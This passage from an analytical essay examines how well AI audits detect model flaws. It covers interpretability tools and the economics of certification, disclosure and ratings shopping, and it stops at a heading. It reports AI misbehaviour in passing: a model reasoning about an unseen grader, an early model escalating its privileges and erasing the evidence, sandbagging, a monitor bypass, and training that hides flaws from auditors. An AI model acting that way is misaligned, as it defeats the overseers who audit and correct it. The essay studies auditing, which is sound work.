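Planted flaws may be unusually easy to detect in a model's internals. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, explain that narrow fine-tuning tends to leave a concept active when nothing in the prompt accounts for it. An auditor of a Taboo model can look at the activations just as an answer begins and pick out any word that is not in the conversation. Natural misbehaviour usually starts from something in the prompt, so it leaves no unexplained concept for the auditor to find.

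Karvonen and colleagues therefore collected odd behaviours that nobody had planted. In one, Google's open model Gemma described a line of code as producing numbers from 2 to 9, when it actually produced numbers from 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts, but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", so the original names had evidently caused the mistake.

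They turned thousands of such experiments into a test. An AI predictor read a transcript and judged whether a proposed edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. Some predictors could also use a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. Predictors with any of these tools did no better than predictors with only the transcript. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and after an overnight search for better ways to use the tools.

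The tools' outputs usually included both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. The natural language autoencoder's output contained an explicit statement of the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Predictors weren't allowed to alter the model's activations and observe the effect, as a real auditor with white-box access could, so the test doesn't rule out better results from more active methods.

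Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had more success. On a benchmark built around a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with their tool did better than agents without it. But the flaw was planted, so the result fits the pattern that Karvonen and colleagues describe.

Output-only auditing has its own weakness. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that output-only audits of models with planted biases succeeded mainly when the models mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, with a correlation of 0.79. Such audits should therefore become less effective as models write down less of their reasoning. Besides the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, Lindsey cites OpenAI's report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

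### The dispute over mechanistic interpretability

Two of the leading interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from reverse engineering whole networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress on them. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes their view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours". In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda said that one influence was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested.

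Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic a year later. The team had long aimed at a full account of how networks work, but now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because investigators of real incidents keep asking what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic already runs monitors built on tools that turn a model's internal activity into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) likewise describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

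Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, is much more optimistic. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the field misread the original evidence when many researchers came to believe in superposition, the idea that networks run out of room and pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If networks do this, they have to be untangled before anyone can read them, which is what sparse autoencoders are for. In preliminary checks of the open model Qwen3-32B, which counted each neuron's positive and negative activity separately, about 90% of neurons had one main job and only 2–4% remained unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could explain about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure.

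Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Cammarata also presents it as a working hypothesis and says that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Even if it is right, knowing what each neuron responds to is far from knowing whether a model will deceive someone. The tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested could already name the relevant concepts but lacked the causal link. Circuits, the connections between neurons, are a natural place to look for that link, and Cammarata studies them too. But circuit tracing was one of the methods that failed to help in Pando, so for now Cammarata's work gives more reason to be hopeful about future audits than to trust current ones.

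The best practical argument for reading internals comes from developers' audits of their own models. Bazzani and Mossing describe two at Anthropic. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, a natural language autoencoder found cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview found a way to give itself extra privileges on a computer and then removed the evidence. The autoencoder's descriptions presented the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

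Karvonen and colleagues are sceptical of such examples. They looked at four published cases in which the same kind of tool had suggested why a model was behaving oddly, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. Their objection is fair when the behaviour is visible, but it is weaker for the hidden reasoning about a grader, because nobody would have known there was anything to explain.

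On this evidence, internals are a decent source of leads. An auditor who gets a lead from a probe and then confirms it by experiment has strong evidence of a flaw. A clean scan is much weaker evidence that a model is sound, because the tools miss so much. Earlier research cited by Taylor and colleagues also showed that a model's internals can look benign when the model is not. This is awkward for an assurance market, because a developer that commissions an audit mostly hopes to buy a clean result.

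### Disagreement, missing answers and stale findings

Honest auditors can easily reach different conclusions about the same model. One group of AuditBench models had a hidden bias against AI regulation. The agent identified it in 8 of 16 runs with a sparse autoencoder and 14 of 16 with activation oracles, so results varied between runs with the same tool as well as between tools. A tool can also make one behavior easier to find and another harder. When given transcripts from Petri, an automated tester, the agent identified models that defer to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but identified models with a hidden concern for animals in only 37 of 64, down from 60.

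Even two copies of one tool can differ. Bazzani and Mossing declined to use one of their tests to compare versions of their autoencoder because the results varied so much with the random numbers used to start training. None of these experiments had several independent teams judge a mixture of sound and flawed models, so nobody knows how often honest verdicts would conflict. If they often conflicted, developers would gain more from shopping for a favorable verdict.

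In these experiments the researchers could tell who was right because they had planted the flaws or could rerun the model with a different prompt. An ordinary audit has no known answers to check against. Karvonen and colleagues note that developers use interpretability tools on questions that no other method can settle, such as whether a model recognized that it was being tested but didn't say so. Developers usually hedge when they publish the results. If an auditor can check the tool's answer by editing the prompt, it hardly needs the tool. Otherwise, nobody finds out whether the tool was right. Planted flaws could be used to test auditors, but auditors who are good at finding them may not be as good at finding natural ones.

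A public failure may eventually expose a flaw in a model, but too late for anyone to examine the model's internals. Henry searched METR's and OpenAI's reports on the July attack on Hugging Face and found no mention of activations or interpretability. METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's researchers couldn't either. It is therefore still unknown whether an audit of that model's internals would have given any warning.

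A finding also describes only one version of a model, and a small amount of training can make the finding out of date. In Taylor and colleagues' game, training on a single correct example stopped the models from sandbagging. That change was an improvement, but a developer's routine updates use far more examples and could just as well introduce a flaw after the audit. Training can also hide a flaw without removing it. On AuditBench, the average success rate for finding the same 14 behaviours was 22.2% after one combination of training methods and 51.3% after another.

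The tools also go out of date quickly. A tool built for one model can still work after light changes to that model. Bazzani and Mossing trained their autoencoder on the ordinary Qwen3-8B, and it could still recover secret words from Taboo versions. But a new generation of model generally needs new tools, and researchers keep replacing the old ones. In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey described a way of reading the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning that was more reliable than two recent versions of the same technique. An auditor who used either of those versions a few months earlier might have passed a model that the new method would flag.

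No experiment has measured, in weeks or months, how long an audit finding stays valid. But Apollo's pilot at OpenAI is due to last four months, and a developer could easily update or replace a model between the auditor's first test and its report.

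## How much of what an auditor finds will reach the public?

A correct and timely finding is useful to outsiders only if somebody publishes it. Economists have modeled this decision for more than forty years, using a seller who may know the quality of its product and a certifier who may sell proof of it. In one model, every seller publishes everything, while in another, every seller pays for a certificate that contains no information. The result depends mostly on what the seller knows at the start and what buyers can observe, and on both points AI audits combine features of different models.

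### When silence is bad news

Suppose that quality in a market is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, and each seller knows its own product's quality and can prove it for free. If nobody proves anything, buyers pay the average, 0.5, for every product. Sellers with quality above 0.5 can then get a higher price by publishing their proof. Once they do, buyers know that the remaining products lie between 0 and 0.5 and offer only 0.25 for them. The sellers above 0.25 then publish too, the price of unproven products falls to 0.125, and this continues until only the worst product is left unproven.

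If buyers treated an unpublished audit as a failed one, any developer with a better result would publish, and no law would have to make them. Economists call this unravelling. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, credit the idea to several economists who published versions of it between 1978 and 1981.

The argument fails when buyers can't tell whether a seller has any proof to show. Ronald Dye pointed out in 1985 that sellers with bad results can then pass themselves off as untested. Suppose that a share p of sellers have no test result, for reasons unrelated to quality. Buyers offer silent sellers a price x, which has to average two groups: the untested, worth 0.5 on average, and the hiders, whose quality lies between 0 and x. In the uniform market this gives

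x = √p / (1 + √p)

If half of all sellers are untested, x is about 0.41, and every tested seller with quality below 0.41 stays silent. Even if only a tenth are untested, x is 0.24, so nearly a quarter of tested sellers hide their results, because buyers can't tell them from sellers who were never tested.

OpenAI's November agreements remove one innocent explanation for silence, which is that no audit took place. Apollo's work there is public knowledge, so people would notice if its reports never appeared. But redaction creates the same ambiguity within a report, because a reader can't tell whether the developer deleted a passage for a good reason, such as security, or because it was embarrassing. Developers can therefore hide embarrassing findings among legitimate deletions, much as sellers with bad test results in Dye's model can hide among sellers who were never tested.

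An assessor can reduce this hiding by stating whether each deletion matters to its conclusions, as GovAI recommends. But because the formula uses a square root, partial measures won't achieve much. Cutting the innocent share from 10% to 1% still leaves 9% of tested sellers hiding.

GovAI also describes an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings altogether, provided that the public still learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. The clause would do little harm if developers had no innocent reason to use it and readers reasoned as the unravelling argument requires, because readers would then assume that a blocked report was terrible. But GovAI warns that a bare statement that a review took place could give some readers a false sense of security. That seems the more likely reaction among the general public. An insurer may ask where the report is, but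 most people will hear only that independent experts examined the model.

### The certificate that says nothing

The sellers discussed so far could prove their quality themselves. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, studied a market where sellers need a certifier to do this and the only certifier maximizes its profit. The certifier observes quality perfectly, announces a flat fee and a rule for what it will reveal, and keeps to both.

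In the uniform market, the certifier can charge 0.5 and give every seller that pays the same certificate. Buyers value an uncertified product at 0 and, if every seller applies, a certified one at the average, 0.5. A seller therefore nets nothing whether or not it buys the certificate, so none gains by refusing. A fee slightly below 0.5 would make them all strictly prefer to pay. The certifier collects the entire value of the market, and buyers learn nothing from the certificate.

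Celik and Strausz (2026) observe in *Informative Certification* that a seller with the worst possible product has no reason to apply for certification. Buyers are therefore right to assume the worst about an uncertified product.

The certifier would earn much less if it published each applicant's exact quality, because weak sellers won't pay a high fee for a certificate that exposes them. If the fee were F, a seller with quality 2F would keep F after paying, which is also the average value of the products left uncertified, so only sellers with quality above 2F would apply. The most profitable fee is 0.25. Half of the sellers pay it, so the certifier collects 0.125 per seller in the market, a quarter of what the empty certificate brings in.

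In the wider class of markets that Lizzeri studies, the monopolist reveals only whether quality is above a minimum standard. A pass at least rules out the worst products.

The flat fee affects how much the certifier reveals. A certifier that charged each seller an amount equal to the quality it certified could reveal everything and still collect 0.5 on average. *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) proves more generally that a profit-seeking certifier earns the same either way but reveals less when it has to charge a flat fee. Regulators have nonetheless favoured flat fees since the financial crisis of 2007–2009, because a certifier that earns more for a better grade has a motive to inflate grades. GovAI wants AI assessors to refuse payments that depend on the result, for the same reason. That looks like the right rule for AI, where an inflated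 pass would be worse than a vague one, but it removes a financial incentive to report results precisely.

In Lizzeri's second result, by contrast, competition among several certifiers can lead to full revelation, though this isn't guaranteed. A rival can offer the best sellers an exact grade at a low price. If they accept, the average quality behind the empty certificate falls, the next-best sellers leave too, and the market unravels as before. The result requires sellers to know their own quality, buyers to see who applies for certification, and certifiers to measure perfectly and keep their word. Auditors of model internals certainly don't measure perfectly, and the result doesn't establish how competition has worked in practice.

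The AI market could move towards the empty certificate if developers needed to be "independently assessed" to do business. Every developer would have to buy the label, and nobody would learn anything from it. The White House Accord, which requires an auditor but doesn't define one, is a step in that direction. However, no auditor today can act like Lizzeri's monopolist. The frontier developers choose their assessors and negotiate the terms, and METR and Transluce are nonprofits that presumably want to inform people.

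### When the seller picks the test

*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a market closer to that balance of power. The seller starts out knowing no more about quality than buyers do, and privately picks a test from a list. The test may not produce a result the seller can prove. If it does, the seller decides whether to publish it. Buyers learn which test the seller took only if the seller publishes.

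DeMarzo and colleagues show that the seller will choose the test for which buyers pay the least when no result is published. Suppose buyers expect everyone to take test A and pay 0.40 for a product with no published result, but would pay only 0.35 if they knew the seller had taken test B. A seller can then secretly take B, publish the result if it is good, and collect 0.40 if it is bad, because buyers still think it took A. The seller earns more this way than by taking A, so buyers can't keep expecting everyone to take A. The same argument rules out any other test for which buyers pay more than the minimum when no result is published.

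This gives sellers a reason to choose pass/fail tests. The price buyers will pay when the seller publishes nothing depends only on the results the seller would hide. Combining all the results it would publish into a single "pass" doesn't change that price, so the seller gains nothing from the extra detail. If a pass/fail test is cheaper or more likely to yield a result, the seller will choose it.

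The pass mark will also be too low, because the seller sets it at the price buyers would pay for a product with no disclosed result. In the uniform market with half of the sellers lacking a result, that price is 0.41, but a mark of about 0.62 would make prices follow quality most closely, as measured by average squared error. A mark of 0.41 groups products that barely pass with excellent ones, though their quality is closer to that of products that failed. DeMarzo and colleagues therefore see a role for a regulator that raises the standard. A monopoly certifier would also raise it, but fewer sellers would take the test because of its fee.

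Their sellers do have one good habit, which is to prefer accurate and reliable tests to noisy ones. The loss comes from the grading.

The relevant detail for AI audits is that the seller chooses its test in secret. If buyers could see which test a seller had taken even when it published nothing, the seller would have no reason to prefer one test over another. A developer keeps this secrecy when it quietly commissions several examinations and mentions one of them, but gives it up by announcing an audit's scope before the work starts. Apollo's agreement does the latter, since the four claims it will test are already public.

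### Facts that the developer did not know

Lizzeri assumes that sellers know everything about their products, while DeMarzo and colleagues assume that sellers know nothing that buyers don't. AI developers are somewhere in between. They know how much they spent on safety, which internal tests went badly and which warnings they overruled, but auditors also tell them things they didn't know. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety problems in unreleased models, which the developers then fixed. In March 2026, METR spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors its AI agents. According to GovAI, METR found several vulnerabilities that nobody had known about. In one, changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitoring entirely.

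Celik and Strausz built their model for this in-between case. They call what the seller already knows "soft information" and what only a test can discover "hard information". In their main example, a product is either good or bad, and each seller privately estimates the chance, θ, that it is good. These estimates are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A buyer who shares the seller's estimate pays θ², and a buyer who knows that the product is good pays 1. A monopoly certifier has several options.

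| What the certifier sells | Average value created | Certifier's profit |
|---|---|---|
| An empty certificate at one price | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| The same empty certificate at a range of prices, with the price paid made public | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A complete test, cheap enough for every seller to take it | 1/2 | 0 |

The first row repeats Lizzeri's result. In the second, a seller that pays 0.49 for its certificate shows buyers that it puts its chances at 0.7. Buyers then pay it 0.49, so it makes no profit. It would also make none at any other price on the list, so it has no reason to lie. The certificate itself still contains no information, but buyers learn everything the sellers believed from the prices the sellers paid. Buyers make better purchases as a result, and the certifier takes the whole gain.

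In the third row, buyers learn the truth and the market creates the most value. But a seller that gives itself a 1% chance of passing will pay almost nothing for the test. To include such sellers, the certifier must charge everyone almost nothing, even confident sellers who would pay more. The certifier's most profitable menu in this example contains no testing. When buyers have more to gain from knowing quality, the certifier sells a complete test to the most confident sellers and a weaker one to the doubtful sellers.

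The prediction that sellers in the second row tell the truth is fragile, because they are indifferent between honesty and lying. Celik and Strausz answer that even a very small chance of a real test makes honesty strictly better for sellers, at almost no cost to the certifier.

They argue that regulators have worried too much about conflicts of interest and fees, when the real problem is that certifiers discover too little. Minimum standards for the tests would address that problem directly, although some weak sellers might then stay away. This is a good argument for specifying how deep an AI audit must go, including whether the auditor gets access to weights and activations. But it doesn't justify ignoring conflicts of interest, because their model assumes that the certifier reports honestly and that the results become public automatically, and both assumptions are in doubt for AI audits.

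Of these models, this one best describes what a developer knows. It suggests that outsiders will learn quite a lot from which kinds of scrutiny developers are willing to accept. A developer that opens its training records to an assessor shows some confidence in their contents, even before the assessor reads them. Under this model, a market will undersupply discovery, and an audit of an AI system's internals is almost entirely discovery. Such audits are also expensive, and a developer with private doubts about its system would be the least eager to pay for one.

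A profit motive can favour discovery. *Selling Evidence Bit by Bit* (Haghpanah, Lin and Siegel, 2026) models a seller who knows nothing that buyers don't and a certifier who can split its evidence into several reports. Buyers can't see what the seller purchases from the certifier. In the paper's example, a plot of land has a 3/4 chance of being stable enough for a house. Stable land is worth 1 and unstable land is worth 0. An engineer, acting as the certifier, who offers one complete report can be sure of selling it only if it is priced below 3/16. At any higher price, buyers might expect the seller not to buy the report. They would then pay 3/4 for untested land, and the seller would be content to accept that.

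Now suppose the land is stable if it has no sinkholes or if the soil is compact enough, and each condition holds with probability 1/2. The engineer can sell a separate report on each condition for just under 1/8. Whatever buyers expect, the seller is tempted to buy one more report, so it buys both and the engineer earns nearly 1/4. The engineer's income keeps rising as the number of reports grows, and the most profitable schemes fully reveal the land's value.

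An AI auditor could likewise sell separate reports on deception, sandbagging and sabotage. Splitting the evidence this way helps the engineer because one good report is enough to prove the land's value. Haghpanah and colleagues show that if the buyers want to build a tall building, which needs both compact soil and no sinkholes, selling the two reports separately earns nothing extra. Most safety claims also need every report to be good, since a model that never sandbags but deceives its users isn't safe. The exception is a claim that either of two findings would establish, such as "either the model is honest or our monitors would catch it". Haghpanah and colleagues also leave out the cost of producing the evidence, which is a large omission for work on model internals.

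### Can a vaguer verdict tell people more?

Coarse grades may also leave the public better informed. In *Coarse Grades*, Harbaugh and Rasmusen (2014) argue that a certifier that cares only about informing buyers should still withhold some detail. Sellers in their model know their own quality, and applying takes time and effort. A mediocre seller won't apply for a grade that reveals its mediocrity, but it may apply for a "pass" that better sellers also receive. Coarser grades therefore give buyers less detail about each certified seller but lead more sellers to get certified.

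The uniform example lets us compare three schemes by their error, which is the average squared gap between a product's true quality and the quality buyers believe it has. With no certification, the error would be 0.083. Under "honours" grading, the certifier publishes exact scores for sellers of the best products and a plain pass for those in the middle.

| Cost of applying | Grading | Sellers that apply | Error |
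|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Exact | 80% | 0.0007 |
| 0.1 | Pass/fail | 50% | 0.0208 |
| 0.1 | Honours | 90% | 0.0002 |
| 0.4 | Exact | 20% | 0.0427 |
| 0.4 | Pass/fail | 50% | 0.0208 |
| 0.4 | Honours | 60% | 0.0107 |

Pass/fail grading beats exact grading only when applying costs more than about 0.31. Honours grading beats both in this example. In some other markets, where high quality is rare and applying is costly, plain pass/fail is best.

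Environmental labels fit the theory. Of 174 voluntary labels in richer countries, Harbaugh and Rasmusen found only 5 with exact or finely divided grades, while all 5 mandatory labels had them. They concede that the difference may arise because governments make labels mandatory where quality is easy to measure.

Asseyer and Weksler reach a similar conclusion with sellers that don't know their own quality. A profit-seeking certifier in their model picks a very revealing test and charges so much that only some sellers take it. Sellers with bad results can then hide among the untested, so the certifier's pricing creates Dye's problem. A regulator could do better by merging all the poor results into one grade. Even the worst grade would then fetch an acceptable price, every seller would get tested, and unravelling would make them all publish. This result assumes that testing costs something and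 that better products are worth more to the sellers themselves. Asseyer and Weksler compare finely graded credit ratings, which cover only about half of American municipal bonds, with the much coarser Energy Star label, which covers 96% of the dishwasher market.

The six companies in the White House Accord have already promised to hire auditors, so lenient grading isn't needed to bring them in. Vague public verdicts may still help, though, because developers can decide how much to let the auditor see. A developer might well open its model's internals to an auditor who will publish only a one-line verdict, but refuse the same access to one who would publish every detail. If readers knew that the one-line verdict came from a much deeper examination, it could be more informative than a long report on a shallow one.

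Harbaugh and Rasmusen's model measures quality on a single scale, and they say it is unsuitable where one failure is enough to fail the product, as in a test for dangerous chemicals. A safety audit is often that kind of test. Merging grades does no harm when the scale measures politeness, but it would if a single grade covered both "no sign of sabotage" and "some signs of sabotage".

### Should failed audits be public?

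Scientific journals seldom reveal which papers they have rejected. Similarly, credit-rating agencies have let issuers pay a "break-up fee" to keep a proposed rating they disliked private. *Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) examines why certifiers hide unfavourable results and whether banning the practice would help.

In one model of certification, a seller can try a demanding certifier first and go to an easier one if that fails. Each seller prefers to keep a rejection secret. But buyers know that some products with the easier certificate were rejected by the demanding certifier, so they value all of them less. This makes the easier certificate less attractive, so more sellers try the demanding certifier first, which gives buyers more reason for suspicion. A demanding certifier with market power benefits from the stigma on its easier rivals, so it also has a reason to keep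 rejections secret.

Farhi and colleagues find that compulsory publication of rejections would make sellers as a group better off but leave buyers knowing less about quality. Many sellers risk the demanding test when rejections are secret, and the results help separate good products from mediocre ones. If rejections were public, sellers with doubts would go straight to the easier certifier, so good and mediocre products would end up with the same certificate. Buyers could be better or worse off overall.

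AI developers could respond in the same way. If failed audits made headlines, a developer with doubts might choose a milder assessor or wait until it was sure of passing. GovAI has a similar concern even without compulsory publication, since developers that choose when to hold a review may do so when they expect good results. Delay would be harmful because an AI system, unlike the products in the theoretical model, can be repaired after an early failure.

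So there is a decent case for keeping the details of a failure private while the developer fixes it, but not for hiding that the audit took place. If the audit's existence and scope are on record from the start, a developer can't hide a failure by pretending there was no audit. GovAI would also have the developer publish which recommendations it will adopt, a plan for adopting them and regular progress reports. Readers could then tell whether a developer that failed an audit fixed the problem or shipped the model anyway.

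## Will developers shop for the most favourable auditor?

A developer that dislikes one auditor's verdict may be able to keep it private and hire another auditor. Banks did something similar with credit ratings, the grades that agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) give bonds to show how likely investors are to be repaid. A bank could ask an agency for a provisional grade, called a shadow or indicative rating, and pay to make it official only if it liked the grade. Most of the research on this kind of shopping grew out of the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when the agencies downgraded thousands of securities they had given their top grade.

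### How honest opinions produce an inflated rating

Shopping can inflate ratings even if no agency lowers its standards. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2009) models a seller who can get ratings from two agencies and publish both, one or neither. Each rating equals the asset's true value plus a random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. But if the seller publishes only the higher rating, the published rating will tend to be too high.

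Suppose auditors' errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation s, which is roughly the typical size of an error. The higher of two opinions then overstates the truth by about 0.56s on average, the highest of three by about 0.85s, and the highest of five by about 1.16s. If auditors scored a model's honesty out of 100 with a typical error of 10 points, a developer could gain about 8.5 points on average by hiring three auditors and showing only the highest score.

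Auditors with the same tools will share some of their errors, which reduces the gain. A shared error raises or lowers every opinion together, so the developer can't escape it by choosing among them. If r is the correlation between the auditors' errors, the part that differs between auditors has a standard deviation of s√(1 − r), and

average overstatement = c × s × √(1 − r)

where c is 0.56, 0.85 or 1.16 for two, three or five opinions. In the example with three auditors, a correlation of 0.5 reduces the gain from 8.5 points to 6.0, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 2.7. Of course, auditors who agree may all be wrong.

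Skreta and Veldkamp call an asset complex if honest ratings of it vary a lot. In their model, the seller has some reason to publish both ratings, because investors pay more for an asset when they are less uncertain about its value. If the asset is fairly simple, the two ratings are close together and the seller gains little by hiding the lower one. As complexity increases, the ratings move further apart, so the seller is more likely to hide one and the published rating is more inflated. The bias disappears only when ratings become so noisy that investors largely ignore them and sellers stop buying them.

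This could explain why seller-paid ratings, in use since the 1970s, caused no obvious trouble until much more complicated securities became common in the 2000s. Sellers who can shop may also have a perverse incentive to favour complex assets, which offer a wider range of ratings to choose from. They would prefer simple assets if they had to publish every rating.

AI models look complex in this sense, because results on AuditBench varied widely between tools and between runs. Buyers might eventually ignore audits this noisy, but they would first have to learn how noisy the audits were.

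### Three auditors and one published pass

In the earlier example, an independent auditor passed 95% of the 900 sound models and 40% of the 100 flawed ones. Now suppose there are three such auditors, whose errors are unrelated. Each developer goes to them in turn, stops at the first pass and publishes only that pass.

| Who gave the published pass | Sound models | Flawed models | Chance of a flaw |
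|---|---|---|---|
| First auditor | 855 | 40 | 4.5% |
| Second auditor, after one fail | 43 | 24 | 36% |
| Third auditor, after two fails | 2 | 14 | 87% |
| Any of the three | 900 | 78 | 8.0% |

If a developer could try three auditors, a pass lowers the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 8.0%, even though none of the auditors in this example is lenient. That is not much better than the 9.2% after a pass from the lenient auditor.

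Three opinions would be very useful if readers saw them all. A sound model passes all three audits 86% of the time and a flawed one only 6.4% of the time, so three published passes cut the chance of a flaw to about 0.8%. The auditors do the same work whether or not readers see every opinion, so the tenfold difference in the chance of a flaw comes entirely from disclosure.

Both results depend on the auditors making independent errors. If shared methods led all three to miss the same 40 flawed models and wrongly fail the same sound ones, the chance that a passed model is flawed would be 4.5% whether readers saw one published pass or three. This would protect readers from auditor shopping, but a second audit would also give them no new information.

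### When readers can correct for shopping

Skreta and Veldkamp assume that investors take published ratings at face value. They defend this by pointing out that most of the historical record came from simple assets, for which ratings shopping hardly mattered. If assets suddenly became more complex, even sensible investors would need time to notice that shopping had become a problem. If investors already understood that sellers choose which ratings to publish, they would assume the worst about any rating withheld, and this would lead sellers to publish every rating, a process known as unravelling.

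That argument requires investors to know that a rating is missing. *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias* (Sangiorgi and Spatt, 2015) examines what happens when fully rational investors can't tell. In the model, a company seeking finance for a project can buy ratings from two honest agencies, one after the other. The company starts out knowing no more about the project than investors do. If everyone can see which agencies it has approached, it publishes every rating it has bought, and the bias disappears.

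If nobody can see those contacts, investors who see a single published rating can't tell whether the company bought only one or bought two and hid the worse one. Rational investors lower the price they pay to allow for this, and their prices are right on average. But they still pay too much for some projects and too little for others, so some bad projects get financed.

The table above has the same problem. An insurer that knows developers can try three auditors should use the 8.0% figure for any published pass. But that figure overstates the risk for the 895 models that passed the first time and greatly understates it for the rest. If the insurer covers only models with less than a 5% chance of a flaw, it will reject all of them, including the 895 it would have covered if it could identify them. To tell the models apart, it needs to know how many auditors each developer tried.

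Secrecy about ratings can also hurt the companies that buy them. In Sangiorgi and Spatt's model, companies would often be better off buying only one rating, but they cannot convince investors that they did, so they buy more than they need and the agencies collect the fees. An AI developer could avoid this by publicly naming its auditor before the audit begins and committing to publish the result, although readers would still have to trust that it hadn't secretly tried another auditor first.

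Sangiorgi and Spatt therefore recommend that companies disclose the indicative ratings they receive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed such a rule in 2009 but never adopted it, and its later rules require disclosure only once a seller decides to buy and publish a rating. Skreta and Veldkamp doubt that any such rule would work perfectly, because an agency can easily pass off an indicative rating as informal advice.

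### Did sellers shop for ratings before the financial crisis?

Before the crisis, banks pooled mortgages and other loans and sold claims on each pool in slices, called tranches. The safest tranches, whose investors got paid first, usually received the top grade, AAA. If sellers were shopping for ratings, tranches with only one rating should have done worse than those with more, since the other agencies had presumably been less generous.

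*The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) checked this with data on 30,499 tranches. After controlling for the type of security and the year, it found that tranches with one rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with two or three. Among tranches first rated AAA, the gap was 13.8 points, although a slightly different version of the comparison gave 7.7 points, which could have been due to chance. The raw downgrade rates show the opposite pattern, but they compare different kinds of securities from different years. By January 2008, agencies had downgraded 12.8% of the tranches with one rating, 16.2% of those with two and 21.8% of those with three.

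Benmelech and Dlugosz conclude that some shopping probably took place but doubt that it was the main cause of the collapse, because more than 80% of the tranches had two or three ratings. The agencies' ratings also had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with one another. (These correlations are different from the r in the formula above, since ratings can agree simply because some tranches really are safer than others.) They put much of the blame on statistical models that underestimated how many borrowers would default at the same time.

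One of their examples shows how a seller can shop for a rating without asking for a second opinion. S&P's model for some securities backed by company debt assumed that defaults in different industries were unrelated, which made the pools of debt look safer. In December 2005, after changing its criteria, S&P put tranches from 18 deals on a watch list, and 14 of those deals had ratings from S&P alone. A seller who knew about the generous assumption could have gone straight to S&P, so there would have been no rejected rating to disclose.

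*Rating Shopping or Catering?* (Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, 2013) reached a different conclusion about collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools built from loans, bonds or tranches of other pools. In its sample of 2,790 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, both Moody's and S&P had rated 84.7% of the AAA capital, so sellers seldom showed just one of the two big agencies' ratings. Investors worried about shopping and demanded about 0.05 percentage points more interest on deals that only one of the two had rated. Yet the odds of an event of default, a formal breach of the deal's terms, were about 0.28 times as high for those deals as for deals with both ratings.

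Benmelech and Dlugosz studied the securities inside CDOs and stopped in January 2008, before much of the damage. Griffin and colleagues followed the CDOs themselves until June 2010, and got similar results when they looked only at the type of CDO in the earlier study. The evidence from Griffin and colleagues seems stronger for CDOs, but only about 11% of their deals had a rating from just one of the two big agencies, and those deals may have been unusual.

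A better explanation, according to Griffin and colleagues, is catering, in which an agency loosens its own standard to keep a client. They compared the two agencies' assumptions for 716 CDOs. The agencies' estimates of default probability differed by 30.3% on average, and their estimates of default correlation by 57.2%. Differences this large should encourage shopping, yet the published ratings matched for 96.3% of the AAA capital that both agencies had rated, because the agencies had adjusted their models' results. When Moody's model supported a AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's model did, S&P typically raised its own figure by 7%. In the reverse case, Moody's raised its figure by about 3.5%. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered larger downgrades, which suggests that the adjustments were not based on better information.

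Shopping and catering are hard to separate, because an agency has little reason to cater unless its client can leave. Eric Kolchinsky, a former manager at Moody's, told the official inquiry into the crisis that he had refused one questionable deal. The banker went to another agency and still got the two AAA ratings he wanted. In a data set, that deal would look like one that had satisfied two agencies, so the number of published ratings doesn't reliably show how much shopping went on.

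Ordinary corporate bonds provide some clearer evidence of shopping. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* (Kronlund, 2019) found that companies tended to use agencies whose ratings were biased in their favour. The pattern was strongest for bonds with only one rating and for complex, hard-to-rate bonds, as Skreta and Veldkamp's theory predicts. Companies also often delayed less favourable ratings until after selling the bonds. Bonds with inflated ratings were more likely to default, but investors demanded higher interest to compensate.

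Other researchers found little or no shopping. Griffin and colleagues cite a study by Becker and Milbourn that found no support for it in corporate bonds, although ratings became more generous after a third agency gained market share. They also report that *Tiebreaker* (Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann, 2009) found some shopping near the lower boundary of investment grade, the ratings that mark a bond as fairly safe. Many investors may hold only bonds above that line, so a slightly better rating there can be worth a lot of money.

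Sellers seem to shop for ratings, but to varying degrees, and most where raters disagree and a particular grade is especially valuable. The evidence is weaker than the theory, partly because researchers can rarely see the ratings that sellers rejected.

### Private letter ratings

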